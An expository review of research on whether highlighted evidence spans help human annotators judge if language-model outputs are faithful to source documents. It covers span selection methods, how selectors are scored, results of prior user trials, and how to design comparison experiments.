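# Do Highlighted Evidence Spans Help People Verify Model Outputs? Testing for Speed, Agreement and Reliance

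## Checking a model's output against a source, and what highlights are meant to do

Highlighted evidence is text that software marks for a person checking whether a language model's output is true to a source document. This person, called an annotator, may be a crowd worker paid by the item, a professional rater or an expert in the field. Annotators compare one claim at a time (a single statement from the output) with the source and judge it correct or incorrect. Developers use these verdicts to score summarisers and question-answering systems. Firms and research groups that use a model to extract data from long documents also need someone to approve the results. Highlights are meant to make the comparison easier, but experiments are needed to show whether they do.

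Annotators check whether the source supports a claim, which is a narrower standard than truth. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Kryściński, McCann and colleagues, 2019) calls this factual consistency and distinguishes it from fact checking, which compares a claim with everything known. A claim that accurately repeats a newspaper's mistake is therefore factually consistent. The 2019 paper cites studies that found inconsistencies in up to 30% of machine-written summaries. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) counts sentences instead of whole summaries and still finds inconsistencies in about 6% of them for leading models such as GPT-5.

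### The B.B. King example

One test case from the 2019 paper illustrates the task. A CNN article reports that the blues guitarist B.B. King had gone into hospital with dehydration and was leaving. Near the end, it cites Angela Moore, a publicist for King's daughter Claudette, who said that "he was back home resting and enjoying time with his grandchildren". A summarisation model turned this into the claim "Angela Moore was back home resting and enjoying time with his grandchildren." Almost every word of the claim appears in the article in the same order, but the model dropped the reporting verb, which made Moore the person resting at home instead of King.

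Kryściński and colleagues ran the article and the claim through FactCCX, a checking model they had built on BERT, a 2018 language model. FactCCX classified the claim as incorrect and returned two spans. The orange span marks the place in the article where support for the claim should be, and the red span marks the part of the claim that the model selected as wrong. An evidence span is a part of the source selected as relevant to a claim, and it becomes a highlight when an annotator sees it marked.

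Without highlights, an annotator has to find the sentence about Moore, in an article that also includes a statement from King and remarks by his daughter, and then judge whether that sentence supports the claim. Judging it means working out who "he" is, which is unclear from the sentence alone, and noticing that the claim attributes his rest and his grandchildren to someone else. The orange highlight is meant to lead the annotator straight to the right line, but the annotator still has to read it and judge whether it supports the claim.

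### Where the effort goes, and where it goes wrong

People who check a model's output against a source mostly complain about having to find the relevant text. Ding and colleagues, who had two graduate students check 2,044 summary sentences, observed that locating the relevant spans took more time than any other part of the job, so they built automatic highlighting into their annotation tool. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, describe the same burden in translation, where annotators spend much of their time scanning for possible errors. Longer sources make the search harder. *LongEval* (2023), a set of guidelines for judging long summaries, gives source lengths of about 3,100 words in one standard dataset and 5,100 in another.

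Annotators also appear to fail at searching the source, and the best evidence for this comes from a study of hotel summaries. In *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025), 124 crowd workers compared short model-written blurbs with the hotel descriptions behind them and marked every stretch of a blurb that the description contradicted, did not mention or gave in a different context. In-house experts then reviewed 60 of the marked stretches and found no error in 32 of them. False marks were more of a problem with longer descriptions. The researchers suspect that workers who could not quickly find a fact in the description marked it as an error, even though the instructions urged them to use the browser's search function.

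This is an untested suspicion. Only 24% of the workers passed the attention checks, so carelessness must account for some of the false marks, and long texts can also make people careless. The sample was also small, at 60 stretches, with 20 from each type of error regardless of how common that type was. Still, the mistake is consistent with a failed search, since someone who overlooks the supporting sentence will reject a true claim. Highlighting that sentence is the obvious remedy. There is no such obvious reason for a highlight to prevent the opposite mistake, false acceptance, in which the annotator passes an incorrect output as correct.

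The two mistakes differ in how much of the source an annotator has to check. One passage is enough to confirm a claim that the source supports. If the model has invented something, no passage will say so, and the annotator can reject the claim with confidence only after looking everywhere the support might have been. Software can highlight the closest passage it finds, but the annotator then has to trust that there isn't a better one elsewhere. The B.B. King claim falls somewhere in between. Nothing in the article says that Moore was not at home with somebody's grandchildren, but anyone who reads the orange sentence can see where the claim came from and how it went wrong.

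There is some direct evidence that highlights reduce searching. *PAGEGUIDE* (Nguyen, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested a browser extension that marks the evidence for a model's answer on the web page itself. Its 92 participants, all students, checked answers with the marks on and off. On tasks confined to a single page, the marks reduced text selections from 4.2 to 1.2 per task and scrolls from 6.0 to 4.6. These counts don't show whether participants judged the answers better, which has to be measured separately.

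Some claims are hard to judge even after the reader has found the right passage, and a perfect highlight would not help with these. Ding and colleagues describe an article that calls Jack Nicklaus the youngest person "to wear a green jacket in 1963", which a model summarised as a win at the Masters Tournament. An annotator who knows that the Masters winner receives a green jacket will accept the summary, but one who doesn't will find no mention of a win in the sentence. On average, about 9% of the model-written sentences in their data needed outside knowledge of this kind. In another case, a summary said that a Chinese chemical plant had moved "due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The article dates the protests to 2007 but not the move, so the verdict depends on which of the two "in 2007" was meant to describe.

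Readers also don't always finish searching before they start judging. In *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification*, Alt, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) give the example of a claim that the album "Telos" is by a band from New York City. One sentence of evidence names the band and another says that it formed in Indianapolis, but neither refutes the claim alone. A reader who finds one of them has to judge that it is not enough and go back to searching. The size of the marked text also shifts work between the two steps. For *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) annotated 200 statements themselves, with citations cut into blocks of one to 32 sentences. They report, as an impression rather than a result, that with blocks of one or two sentences they often had to read beyond the citation before they could judge, while with blocks of 16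 or more, locating the relevant part "became the work itself".

### Four displays under one name

Researchers use "highlighting" for at least four displays, and a result about one of them need not hold for the others.

The simplest kind of highlight marks the text in the source that supports the model's output, like the orange span in the King article. PageGuide's highlights are of this kind, as are the "hints" that *LongEval* examines. In a variant, *LAQuer* (2025), the user selects part of the output and gets back the matching part of the source. It was designed this way because ready-made citations often send the reader through irrelevant text or cover only part of what the reader wants to check.

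A second display marks suspected errors in the output, like the red span in the claim about Moore. It shortens the search through the output rather than the source. That suits translation, where the matching source sentence is usually easy to find. Zouhar and colleagues fill in suspected error spans before the annotator starts. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, showed such marks to 42 professional editors of machine translations and found that the marks' usefulness depended heavily on the subject area, the language and the editor's speed. A graded version, covered in *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), colours every phrase of an answer by its estimated factuality.

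In *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025), the model first rewrites the question with tags around its key facts, then tags the same facts where they recur in its answer. The reader sees each matching pair in one colour. The King example suggests that these matches could mislead readers. "Angela Moore", "back home resting" and "his grandchildren" would all have matches in the article, but the claim would still be wrong because it combines them incorrectly.

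Finally, some tools quote passages apart from the source. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave one group of participants only three paragraphs of the article for each answer they had to check. These were chosen to match the answer using BM25, a standard search-engine formula that scores shared words. Alt and colleagues present a ranked list of single sentences and expect people to stop reading when they have enough. Quoting passages this way removes the surrounding text, so someone who sees only the sentence about Moore can't tell who "he" is.

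All four displays differ from a suggested verdict, such as the word "incorrect" beside the claim, and from a written explanation, such as "the article says that King was at home, not Moore". A verdict or an explanation gives the annotator a judgment, whereas a highlight is only meant to help the annotator find the relevant text. In practice, highlights can suggest a judgment too, especially when they mark suspected errors. A red mark on a name is hard not to read as a sign that the name is wrong, and a claim without any red looks as if it has been checked and found correct. Some tools also combine highlights with other kinds of help. *GenAudit* (2024) links each summary sentence to evidence in the source and also proposes deletions and corrections, so a trial of the complete tool could not show which part had helped.

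### Evidence for a reader, or an explanation of the model

A highlighted span can mark text that supports a claim or text that led the model to produce it. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, call the first kind of attribution corroborative and the second contributive. For corroborative attribution, they cite an older test: a passage P supports a statement s if a reader would agree that "According to P, s". Anyone can apply this test, and it doesn't refer to the model. Contributive attribution is causal, so establishing it requires inspecting the model or running experiments on it. *ContextCite* (2024), for instance, scores each sentence in a model's context by its causal effect on the response.

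A citation can support an answer even when the model didn't draw the answer from the cited document. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) illustrates this with the capital of Germany. A model may generate "Berlin" from its training and only afterwards search for a document to cite. If that document contains the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin", the citation supports the answer but misreports where the answer came from. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues call this post-rationalisation, and it affected up to 57% of citations in their experiments.

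Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a control. Their model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. They copied four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman television episode and asked again. The answer stayed the same, but the citation moved to the episode, although the Ledger article was still available. Planting words moved the citation in 9% to 15% of cited sentences on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 3% on a set based on other web pages. Their model was far smaller than the one in the original study, so the fact that these figures are below 57% is only weak evidence that the problem has shrunk.

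Most of this does not matter to an annotator, whose job is to decide whether the source supports the claim. The sentence about Berlin settles that whether or not the model used it. The same holds for the orange span in the King article, where the model is the checker rather than the summariser. Kryściński and colleagues describe FactCCX's spans as explaining the model's decision, but its training does not guarantee that the verdict depended on them. They trained it on sentences that they had taken from news articles and altered by rule, for example by swapping a name or adding a "not". The target spans marked where each sentence had stood in the article and where they had changed it, so the training taught the model to point to the right place.

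Wallat and colleagues argue that documents in law or medicine may be too complex for a simple check of support, and that it then still matters whether the model really drew on what it cites. A model that cites by matching words will also sometimes produce bad evidence, in addition to a bad explanation. An annotator who saw only the Batman episode would find nothing about the film's cast and might well reject a true claim.

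### What an experiment has to measure

A test of highlights should record four outcomes. Time is how long annotators take per item, and agreement is how often they reach the same verdict, usually reported as kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the gold label, which the experimenters treat as true and set without the highlights under test. Reliance is how far annotators follow the highlight or the output, both when it is right and when it is wrong. Irons and colleagues distinguish reliance, which is behaviour, from trust, an attitude they measure by questionnaire. Annotators who accept whatever the highlights suggest will be fast and will agree with one another, so time and agreement can't distinguish help from compliance. Overall accuracy can rise because most highlights are sound, even if it falls on the few items where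 they mislead. A rate of reliance is hard to interpret without knowing how often the highlights were sound.

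## Choosing the spans and measuring how good they are

The quality of highlights depends on the selector, the software that picks evidence spans from the source. Developers build selectors in four main ways, which tend to produce different errors, so knowing how a tool's selector was built gives a fair idea of what its bad highlights will look like.

### How software picks spans

A trained selector learns from examples in which people or a program have marked the right spans. Given a source and a claim or question, it returns the stretches of text it scores highest. FactCCX, the checker from the B.B. King example, works this way. Wilson and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Privacy Policies at Scale*, built a simpler one to help people answer nine questions about a website's privacy policy, such as whether the site collects health information. Law and privacy students picked out telling phrases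 from passages that experts had selected, and the researchers turned the phrases into 110 search patterns. A classifier for each question then used the patterns and each paragraph's vocabulary to estimate how likely the paragraph was to be relevant. Such a selector is dependable only on documents similar to those it learned from. It also ranks paragraphs against each other, so one always ranks first, even if none is relevant.

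Newer tools tend to prompt a general-purpose language model to copy out the evidence word for word. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* to trace errors in deep research systems, in which several AI agents search the web and write a cited report. They gave GPT-5 mini a sentence that an agent had written, along with everything the agent had read, and asked for every supporting span, including redundant and partial ones. One check then tested whether each span appeared verbatim in the input, and another tested whether the spans together supported the sentence. If either check failed, the model tried again with a critique of its first attempt.

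The verbatim check catches invented quotations, but it doesn't show whether the model copied the right words. In a validation by Hirsch and colleagues that covered only 50 sentences, the spans agreed with human annotators' judgements on 75% of the relevant sentences. A genuine quotation can also mislead when it's taken out of context. The same researchers used a model to check whether full web pages supported the snippets that search agents had copied from them. The model judged that the full page didn't support 3.8% of the snippets in one system and 6.4% in another, because the copying had removed context that the snippets needed, as with the "he" in the sentence about Angela Moore.

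Passage retrieval needs neither training examples nor a prompt. It searches the source's passages using the claim as the query and returns those with the highest match scores. Some systems score passages by counting shared words, as Irons and colleagues did with BM25, and others by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Retrieval finds text on the same topic as the claim, even if that text doesn't show whether the claim is true. It may rank a paragraph about another person with the same surname above a sentence that refutes the claim in different words.

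To attribute a claim to parts of the input, a developer can delete sentences from the input and measure how much less likely the model that wrote the claim becomes to write it again. This gives every sentence a score, of the kind that ContextCite produces. The scores are good for finding where an error came from. For example, the sentence about Moore would presumably score high for the claim that she was resting at home. But a sentence that contradicts the claim will score close to zero if the model failed to use it, because it had little effect on the output. If the source states a fact twice, both statements can also score low, because deleting either one alone changes little.

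### Precision, recall and contrary evidence

Researchers usually score a selector against gold spans, which are the pieces of text that people have marked as relevant to the claim. Precision is the share of the highlighted text that belongs to the gold spans. Recall is the share of the gold spans that the selector highlighted. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high. Researchers can compute these scores over words, sentences or paragraphs.

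Suppose that a news report of 40 sentences covers a factory fire, and a model's summary claims that the factory reopened in March. Sentences 4, 11 and 18 mention the owner's plan to reopen in March. Sentence 33 says that inspectors delayed the reopening until June. These four sentences are the gold spans. Two selectors highlight five sentences each:

| | Selector A | Selector B |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted sentences | 4, 7, 11, 18, 25 | 4, 7, 11, 25, 33 |
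| Precision | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| Recall | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Recall of contrary evidence | 0/1 = 0 | 1/1 = 1 |

The standard scores are identical, but an annotator who reads only A's highlights will probably accept a false claim. Irrelevant highlights such as sentences 7 and 25 add a few seconds each. A missing highlight is harder to recover from, because the annotator would have to read the unmarked text, which highlights are supposed to make unnecessary. If the missing sentence supports the claim, another may provide the same support. But a single contrary sentence can overturn a claim that three others seem to support, so it is the worst one to miss when checking a model's output.

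Wilson and colleagues favoured recall for similar reasons. They preferred to highlight some irrelevant paragraphs because annotators might ignore important text outside the highlights. With five paragraphs highlighted per question, their selection included 91% of the paragraphs that experts had chosen, and with ten it included 94%. The policies averaged about 41 paragraphs, so gaining the extra three points meant highlighting roughly a quarter of the document.

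The request also has to cover contrary evidence. Hirsch and colleagues asked their model only for supporting spans, which suited their goal of finding out whether any support existed. In an annotation tool, the same prompt would tend to produce selector A. It would be safer to ask separately for text that conflicts with the claim, and to report recall on that text as its own figure. Published results rarely include such a figure. For example, Nguyen and colleagues report an F1 for PageGuide of 0.65 on single-page tasks and 0.49 on multi-step ones, but they don't separate supporting from contrary evidence.

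### How far people agree on the right spans

Gold spans depend on who marks them. *LITEX* (2025) tested this on a small scale with e-SNLI, a 2018 collection of sentence pairs in which annotators had marked the words that explained why one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Two new annotators marked the words afresh for 201 items. Their overlap, the number of words both had marked divided by the number either had marked, was 0.889. Their overlap with the original e-SNLI highlights was lower, at 0.659 for one annotator and 0.712 for the other.

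For a single item, an overlap of 0.7 equals an F1 of about 0.82. A selector with an F1 around 0.8 against the e-SNLI highlights would therefore match them about as closely as these two people did. A much higher score might only mean that the selector had learned the original group's habits.

Even the 0.889 is probably higher than a checking project would get. The two annotators saw the correct label and a written explanation, which someone checking a claim wouldn't have, and only had to mark the words that fitted the explanation. They also had little text to search, because the first sentence of each pair averaged about 14 words.

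People can also mark the same words for different reasons. In one item, two annotators highlighted "sweatshirt" and "tank top", one because people don't usually wear the two together and the other because nobody wears a tank top in Alaska. A highlight only shows which words someone marked, so overlap between highlights doesn't establish that people would defend their verdicts in the same way.

### The 2019 trials

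In *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks*, Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019) ran the fullest test of how highlight quality affects annotators. They rated highlights by their likely effect on a decision instead of their overlap with gold spans. A good highlight held enough information to decide correctly, a suboptimal one might help although better text was available, a neutral one gave no information either way, and a bad one could lead an annotator to the wrong answer. Two researchers rated 2,722 highlights that crowd workers had made in an earlier round, and their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.66 to 0.87 across the three datasets. They counted good and suboptimal highlights as useful.

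The annotators classified documents rather than checking a model's claims, but the tasks are similar because a sentence or two might answer the question asked about each document. Two of the datasets contained abstracts of scientific papers. In one, annotators had to say whether the study involved adults over 60, and in the other, whether it involved technology for online social interaction. In the third dataset, they had to say whether an Amazon review was about a book.

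In the first experiment, 1,337 annotators were randomly assigned to six arms and made 14,085 judgements. In four arms, 0%, 33%, 66% or 100% of the documents had useful highlights, and the rest had only useless or misleading ones. The fifth, aggregated arm combined all the highlights that earlier workers had made on a document, with darker shading for words that more workers had marked. The sixth arm was unassisted. Annotators in the assisted arms were told that the highlighting *might* help, but not how good it was. Each person judged at most 18 documents.

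| Question | Median accuracy, unassisted | Median accuracy, 100% useful | Median time, unassisted | Median time, fastest assisted arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older adults? | 0.67 | 0.78 | 12.75 s | 12.41 s (aggregated) |
| Online social interaction? | 0.67 | 0.67 | 32.52 s | 18.51 s (0% useful) |
| About a book? | 0.94 | 0.94 | 15.62 s | 9.45 s (100% useful) |

Fully useful highlights made annotators significantly faster on two of the three datasets. The exception was the question about older adults, which people could already answer quickly by looking for an age or a phrase such as "older adults". Accuracy did not improve significantly on any dataset. It rose from 0.67 to 0.78 on one, but the differences between arms there could easily be due to chance (p = 0.51).

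Ramírez and colleagues conclude that bad highlighting can hurt accuracy and that this was consistent across all three datasets, but their tests support a narrower claim. The only assisted arm significantly less accurate than the unassisted one was the 33% arm on the book reviews. On the question about online interaction, the 0% arm did significantly worse than the 100% arm, but not significantly worse than the unassisted arm.

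A breakdown of the online-interaction answers suggests that misleading highlights caused most of the drop in answer quality. The researchers scored the answers with F1, and the unassisted arm reached 0.72. On documents with neutral highlights, the three arms that had them scored between 0.68 and 0.70. On documents with misleading highlights, the scores were 0.55 in the 66% arm, 0.18 in the 33% arm and 0.33 in the 0% arm. These figures come without significance tests, and the documents that attracted misleading highlights may have been harder. Still, the gap between neutral and misleading highlights is so wide that a single rate of "irrelevant highlights" would hide how often highlights mislead.

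### The odd speed of the 0% arm

On the online-interaction question, annotators in the 0% arm, who never saw a useful highlight, were the fastest. They took 18.51 seconds, compared with 32.52 for annotators who saw no highlights. Ramírez and colleagues suggest that annotators in the 0% arm learned that the highlights were worthless or deceptive, so they ignored them and looked at other parts of the text.

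This could explain why consistently useless highlights were quicker to deal with than mixed ones, which an annotator has to keep testing. It is a less convincing explanation for the 14 seconds saved compared with the unassisted arm, because someone who ignores the highlights should work at about the unassisted speed, unless the highlights show them where not to look. Some annotators may also have read less carefully, which would fit the arm's lower accuracy compared with the 100% arm. The experiment did not record what people read, so it can't show which explanation is right, but in either case annotators' speed is poor evidence of highlight quality.

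### Longer tasks and machine-made highlights

A second, more demanding experiment used only long abstracts and the online-interaction question. It compared unassisted annotators with others who had useful highlights on 83% of the documents. With six abstracts on a page instead of three, highlights cut the median time per decision by 44%, from 23.43 to 13.09 seconds. With three to a page but twice as many pages, they cut it by 34%, from 31.45 to 20.65 seconds. Median accuracy was 0.67 in every group.

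Highlights also affected who did the work. Of the people assigned to the longer pages, 41% took up the task when it had highlights and 23% when it did not. This makes it easier to recruit annotators, but it also makes the two groups harder to compare. Ramírez and colleagues point out that those who stayed without highlights were probably more committed. If committed people are also slower and more careful, the experiment overestimates the time saved and could miss a small benefit to accuracy.

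Annotators in the assisted arms of the first experiment made fewer mistakes as they moved through the task, while those in the unassisted arm did not. On the online-interaction question, annotators with highlights spent less time on long abstracts than on short ones. The researchers think these annotators may have relied more on the highlights when there was more text to read.

In the third experiment, which collected 8,129 judgements from 1,035 annotators, software chose the highlights. Two of the selectors, BertSum and Refresh, were summarisers that picked an important sentence without using the question. The third, Bert-QA, was trained to select highlights and also received the question. Between 18% and 62% of the highlights were useful, depending on the selector and dataset. No selector raised accuracy significantly. All three saved time on the online-interaction question, but on the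 book reviews only a hand-picked set of their best highlights saved time. When the researchers pooled the answers, all three selectors led to a lower F1 than no highlights on every dataset.

Those selectors date from 2019 and are now outdated. Hirsch and colleagues report 75% agreement with annotators for a prompted model in 2026, which suggests better spans, although it doesn't measure how useful the spans are for a decision. The result that still matters is that the benefit of highlights depends on their quality. Highlights tended to save time when at least two-thirds of the documents had useful ones, and people were slowest with a mixture of mostly bad ones and some good ones. Ramírez and colleagues recommend showing only high-confidence highlights or merging the output of several selectors. Merged human highlights gave slightly better pooled answers than no highlights on all three datasets,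 but merged machine highlights did so on only one, since merging can't remove errors that most of the selectors share.

### Bad highlights in reading research

Well before anyone used highlights to check language models, psychologists had found that they can harm readers. According to Ramírez and colleagues, Fowler and Barker showed in 1974 that students remembered the highlighted parts of a text better than the rest. But Gier, Kreiner and Natz-Gonzalez (2009), in *Harmful Effects of Preexisting Inappropriate Highlighting on Reading Comprehension and Metacognitive Accuracy*, replicated earlier findings that reading a text with the wrong parts already highlighted impairs comprehension. They also found that it made readers worse at judging how well they had understood the passage.

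If the same holds for annotators, asking them how confident they are will not reliably identify the items on which a highlight misled them. The effect may vary between people, though. In *Do highlights affect comprehension?*, Dodson, Freund and Kopak grouped readers by cognitive style, meaning how much their perception of a detail depends on its surroundings, and report significant harm from irrelevant highlights for one of the groups. Both studies tested comprehension of a passage. An annotator only needs to understand enough to judge one claim, so the harm could be smaller, or larger if the claim depends on a sentence that isn't highlighted.

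### Highlighted privacy policies

Wilson and colleagues tested their selector on 12 privacy policies, with ten annotators per policy in each of three arms. The median time to answer all nine questions was 19 minutes 14 seconds without highlights, 18 minutes 21 seconds with ten paragraphs highlighted and 16 minutes 40 seconds with five. The differences were not statistically significant. The researchers took the answers without highlights from an earlier round of annotation, so they randomly assigned people only between the two highlighted arms.

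Without highlights, annotators got 63 of 64 questions right (98.4%), compared with 64 of 66 (97.0%) with ten paragraphs highlighted and 61 of 63 (96.8%) with five. These counts cover only questions on which at least eight of the ten annotators agreed, out of 90 with a clear expert answer. They appear in the *Corrigendum for "Crowdsourcing Annotations for Websites' Privacy Policies"*, which corrects the study's first report, from 2016. Annotators made only one more mistake in each highlighted condition than without highlights, a difference far too small to show that highlighting is either harmful or safe.

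The corrigendum also withdraws a claim that highlights made the task feel easier. It keeps the claim that highlighting "can reduce task completion time without impacting annotation accuracy", which is stronger than the statistics support.

Almost all annotators with highlights said they read some of the unmarked text, and about half said they did so only when the highlights had not given them an answer. That habit would work well when the marked paragraphs are obviously irrelevant, but when those paragraphs appear to answer the question, annotators who read this way would miss an exception in an unmarked paragraph.

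### When there is no evidence to show

A claim that the model invented is the hardest case for a selector, because no passage supports it and perhaps none contradicts it. Ramírez and colleagues found that when a paper had nothing to do with technology for social interaction, Bert-QA still picked out excerpts associated with the idea, and some of these were misleading. Wilson's selector had the same limitation because it marked five or ten paragraphs for every question. In the full set of 26 policies, experts judged 25 to be unclear or silent on whether the site collected health information. For a question like that, most or all of the highlights would have been irrelevant.

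Wilson's annotators seem to have coped. They could answer that the policy did not address the issue, and they agreed on about as many questions with highlights as without. However, the researchers do not report accuracy separately for the policies where that was the correct answer. A paragraph of legal text about another topic may also be easier to dismiss than a sentence that shares a name and a date with the claim.

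When people highlight their own reasons, they handle missing evidence differently. In one *LITEX* item, the first sentence describes a man in a winter coat in front of a blue railing, and the second, the one to be judged, adds that the railing is in front of a frozen lake. The explanation is that the text "does not say anything about there being a lake". For explanations of this type, annotators marked very little in the first sentence and more in the second, which contained the unsupported detail.

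A tool has three obvious options when its selector finds no good evidence, and neither Ramírez nor Wilson compared them.

Showing no highlight avoids pointing annotators to a misleading passage, and Ramírez and colleagues suggest it for questions that the text can't answer. But an annotator who sees no highlight doesn't know whether the search found nothing, the software failed or the claim needed no evidence. Some will search the whole source, as they should, but others may assume there is no problem with the claim.

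A message that the selector found nothing removes this ambiguity, but it may suggest to annotators that the claim is false. How reliably it indicates an unsupported claim depends on how common such claims are. Suppose that 60 of 1,000 claims have no support, and that the selector correctly returns nothing for 54 of them. If it also misses the evidence for 5% of the 940 supported claims, it wrongly returns nothing for another 47. Annotators who reject every claim with this message would then catch most of the unsupported claims but also reject almost as many supported ones. The wording should therefore describe the search ("no matching passage found in this document") and leave open whether the claim is false.

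Showing the nearest passage is most useful when the model has distorted something real, as in the B.B. King example. It is the riskiest display when the model has invented the claim, because shared words can make an irrelevant passage look like support, and the passage is highlighted in the same colour as real evidence. A sensible compromise is to state that the search found no support and show the nearest passage in a different style, labelled as the closest match. This requires a selector that can distinguish weak matches from strong ones, and a trial to test whether annotators take the label into account.

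The usual scores also miss this failure. Recall is undefined (zero divided by zero) for a claim with no gold spans, and a developer who averages only over claims with evidence will leave these claims out. Developers should therefore include claims without evidence in the test set and separately report how often the selector returns nothing for them. They should also report how often it returns nothing for claims that do have evidence, since a selector that never highlights anything would get a perfect score on the first measure.

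## Designing the comparison: arms, items, annotators and sample size

A trial of highlights compares groups of judgements, or arms, that differ only in which text is highlighted for the annotator. The simplest trial has two arms, one with highlights and one without. If annotators do better with highlights, the display helped them, but the selector's choice of sentences may have contributed little. Any coloured text breaks up a long page, and it may suggest that software has already checked the claim. Two more arms can separate these effects. One highlights random sentences, equal in number and length to the real highlights, and the other highlights sentences that the experimenters picked because they point to the wrong verdict.

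| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Real highlights and none | The total effect of the tool with its current selector |
| Random highlights and none | The effect of marked text as such |
| Real and random highlights | The value of picking the right sentences |
| Misleading highlights and none | The harm done when the selector picks the wrong evidence |
| Misleading and random highlights | The extra harm from evidence that points the wrong way, compared with evidence that is merely useless |

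Lai and Tan's *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) shows why the random arm is worth including. Crowd workers tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from deceptive ones, with help from a simple classifier that was right 87% of the time. When the display showed the classifier's prediction and shaded the ten words that weighed most in it, workers followed the prediction 78.7% of the time. When it shaded ten random words instead, they followed it 73.4% of the time, still significantly more often than workers who saw the prediction alone. The difference between real and random shading was also significant, so the choice of words mattered. Without the random arm, however, the entire effect would have been attributed to that choice. The highlights explained a prediction rather than marking evidence in a source, so the size of the effect may not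 carry over to checking a claim.

Randomly highlighted sentences should come from outside the gold spans, or some of them will be real evidence. They should also appear at similar places in the document as the gold spans, since annotators notice colour at the top of a page sooner than at the bottom.

Annotators who see only misleading highlights may learn to ignore them, which is how Ramírez and colleagues explained the speed of their 0% arm. In a working tool, bad highlights appear among good ones that annotators have come to trust. A misleading arm is therefore more realistic if only one item in five, say, has a misleading highlight and the rest have real ones. The analysis then compares the items with misleading highlights to the same items in the other arms. Nobody should reuse the verdicts from this arm for another purpose.

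The output text must be identical in every arm. A model that also has to produce highlights may write a different answer, perhaps a longer or more accurate one, and annotators in the two arms would then be judging different claims. The safe procedure is to generate each output once and delete the highlights for the unassisted arm, as Nguyen and colleagues did with the tags in HoT's responses. The source text, answer buttons and time limit should also match.

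### One arm for each annotator, or both

Researchers can assign each annotator to a single arm (a between-subjects design) or have each annotator work both with and without highlights (a within-subjects design). Annotators vary in skill and patience, and a within-subjects design removes much of that variation by comparing people with themselves. Its weakness is carry-over, where working in one condition affects how people work in the next. For example, someone who has spent half an hour jumping from highlight to highlight may skim when the highlights disappear.

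*The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) used both between-subjects and within-subjects designs to test whether people benefit from AI assistance that doesn't work. In the first experiment, each participant was in only one condition, so that trying one system would not interfere with evaluating the other. In the second, each participant used both systems, which increased statistical power.

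Practice also changes people's performance. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), unassisted accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.7% between the first and last waves of fact-checking by the same pool of raters. If everyone in a within-subjects trial starts without highlights, a similar improvement will look like a benefit of highlighting.

Counterbalancing deals with practice by varying the order. Suppose that a trial has 50 items, split into sets A and B of equal difficulty. Four groups of annotators are enough:

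| Group | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set A with highlights | Set B without |
| 2 | Set A without | Set B with highlights |
| 3 | Set B with highlights | Set A without |
| 4 | Set B without | Set A with highlights |

Each set appears equally often in each arm and in each half, so neither practice nor a difference in difficulty favours one arm. Nobody sees an item twice, because a person who has already judged a claim may remember the verdict. Nguyen and colleagues followed the same rule in the PageGuide study. All the claims from one document should also go in the same set, because an annotator who has read a long report to check one claim already knows where to look for the next.

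*eTracer* (2026) tested three conditions: source documents without highlights, with supporting sentences highlighted in green, and with contradicting sentences also highlighted in red. Its 30 participants followed a Williams Latin square, in which each condition appears equally often in each position and equally often after each of the others. With three conditions, this balance requires six orders.

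Counterbalancing doesn't correct for carry-over that runs in only one direction. If highlights make people careless afterwards, but working without them has no lasting effect, the unassisted arm will include some careless judgements from people who had highlights first, and highlights will look better than they are. Researchers can check for this by analysing only the judgements made before annotators switch conditions, which amounts to a between-subjects trial with half the data. A within-subjects design with this check is usually the efficient choice for comparing real highlights with none. Testing misleading highlights requires separate annotators, since people who catch one may distrust every highlight that follows.

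Random assignment on a crowdsourcing platform requires software that recognises returning workers. In preparatory runs, Ramírez and colleagues found that the same workers were taking part in several tasks. For the main experiments, their server assigned each new worker at random to one of the arms with the fewest workers, and sent returning workers to their original arm. All the arms ran at the same time so that differences between, say, weekday and weekend workers would not bias the comparison.

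A placebo test compares two identical conditions, so a significant difference between them points to a fault in the assignment or the analysis. In *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), three of the groups had no variation to test, but the software still assigned participants to a "baseline" and a "variation" that were identical. The researchers found no significant difference in any of the three groups.

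### Natural errors, planted errors and gold labels

Natural errors, which a model makes without being told to, are the ones a checking project needs to catch, but they can be scarce. When annotators for *eTracer* compared human-written answers with their source documents, they found 4,565 pairs of sentences in which the source supported the answer and only 94 in which it contradicted the answer. The researchers therefore wrote contradicting passages and added them to the sources, which produced another 3,246 pairs. Some contradictions were explicit, such as "30%" changed to "70%". Others took some inference to spot. For example, the claim that a drug reduces mortality might be paired with a passage reporting that patients who took it survived no longer than those on a placebo.

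Planted errors may be a poor guide to natural ones. In *eTracer*, three checking models that the researchers had trained mostly on planted contradictions reached F1 scores of 70 to 75 out of 100 on a test set that also consisted mostly of planted ones, but each recognised at most one of the set's 24 natural contradictions. *eTracer*'s own model, which reads all the sentences together, recognised 18 of them. Human annotators may do better on natural errors than the three models, but a trial with only planted errors cannot test this. It is best to include both kinds and report the results separately.

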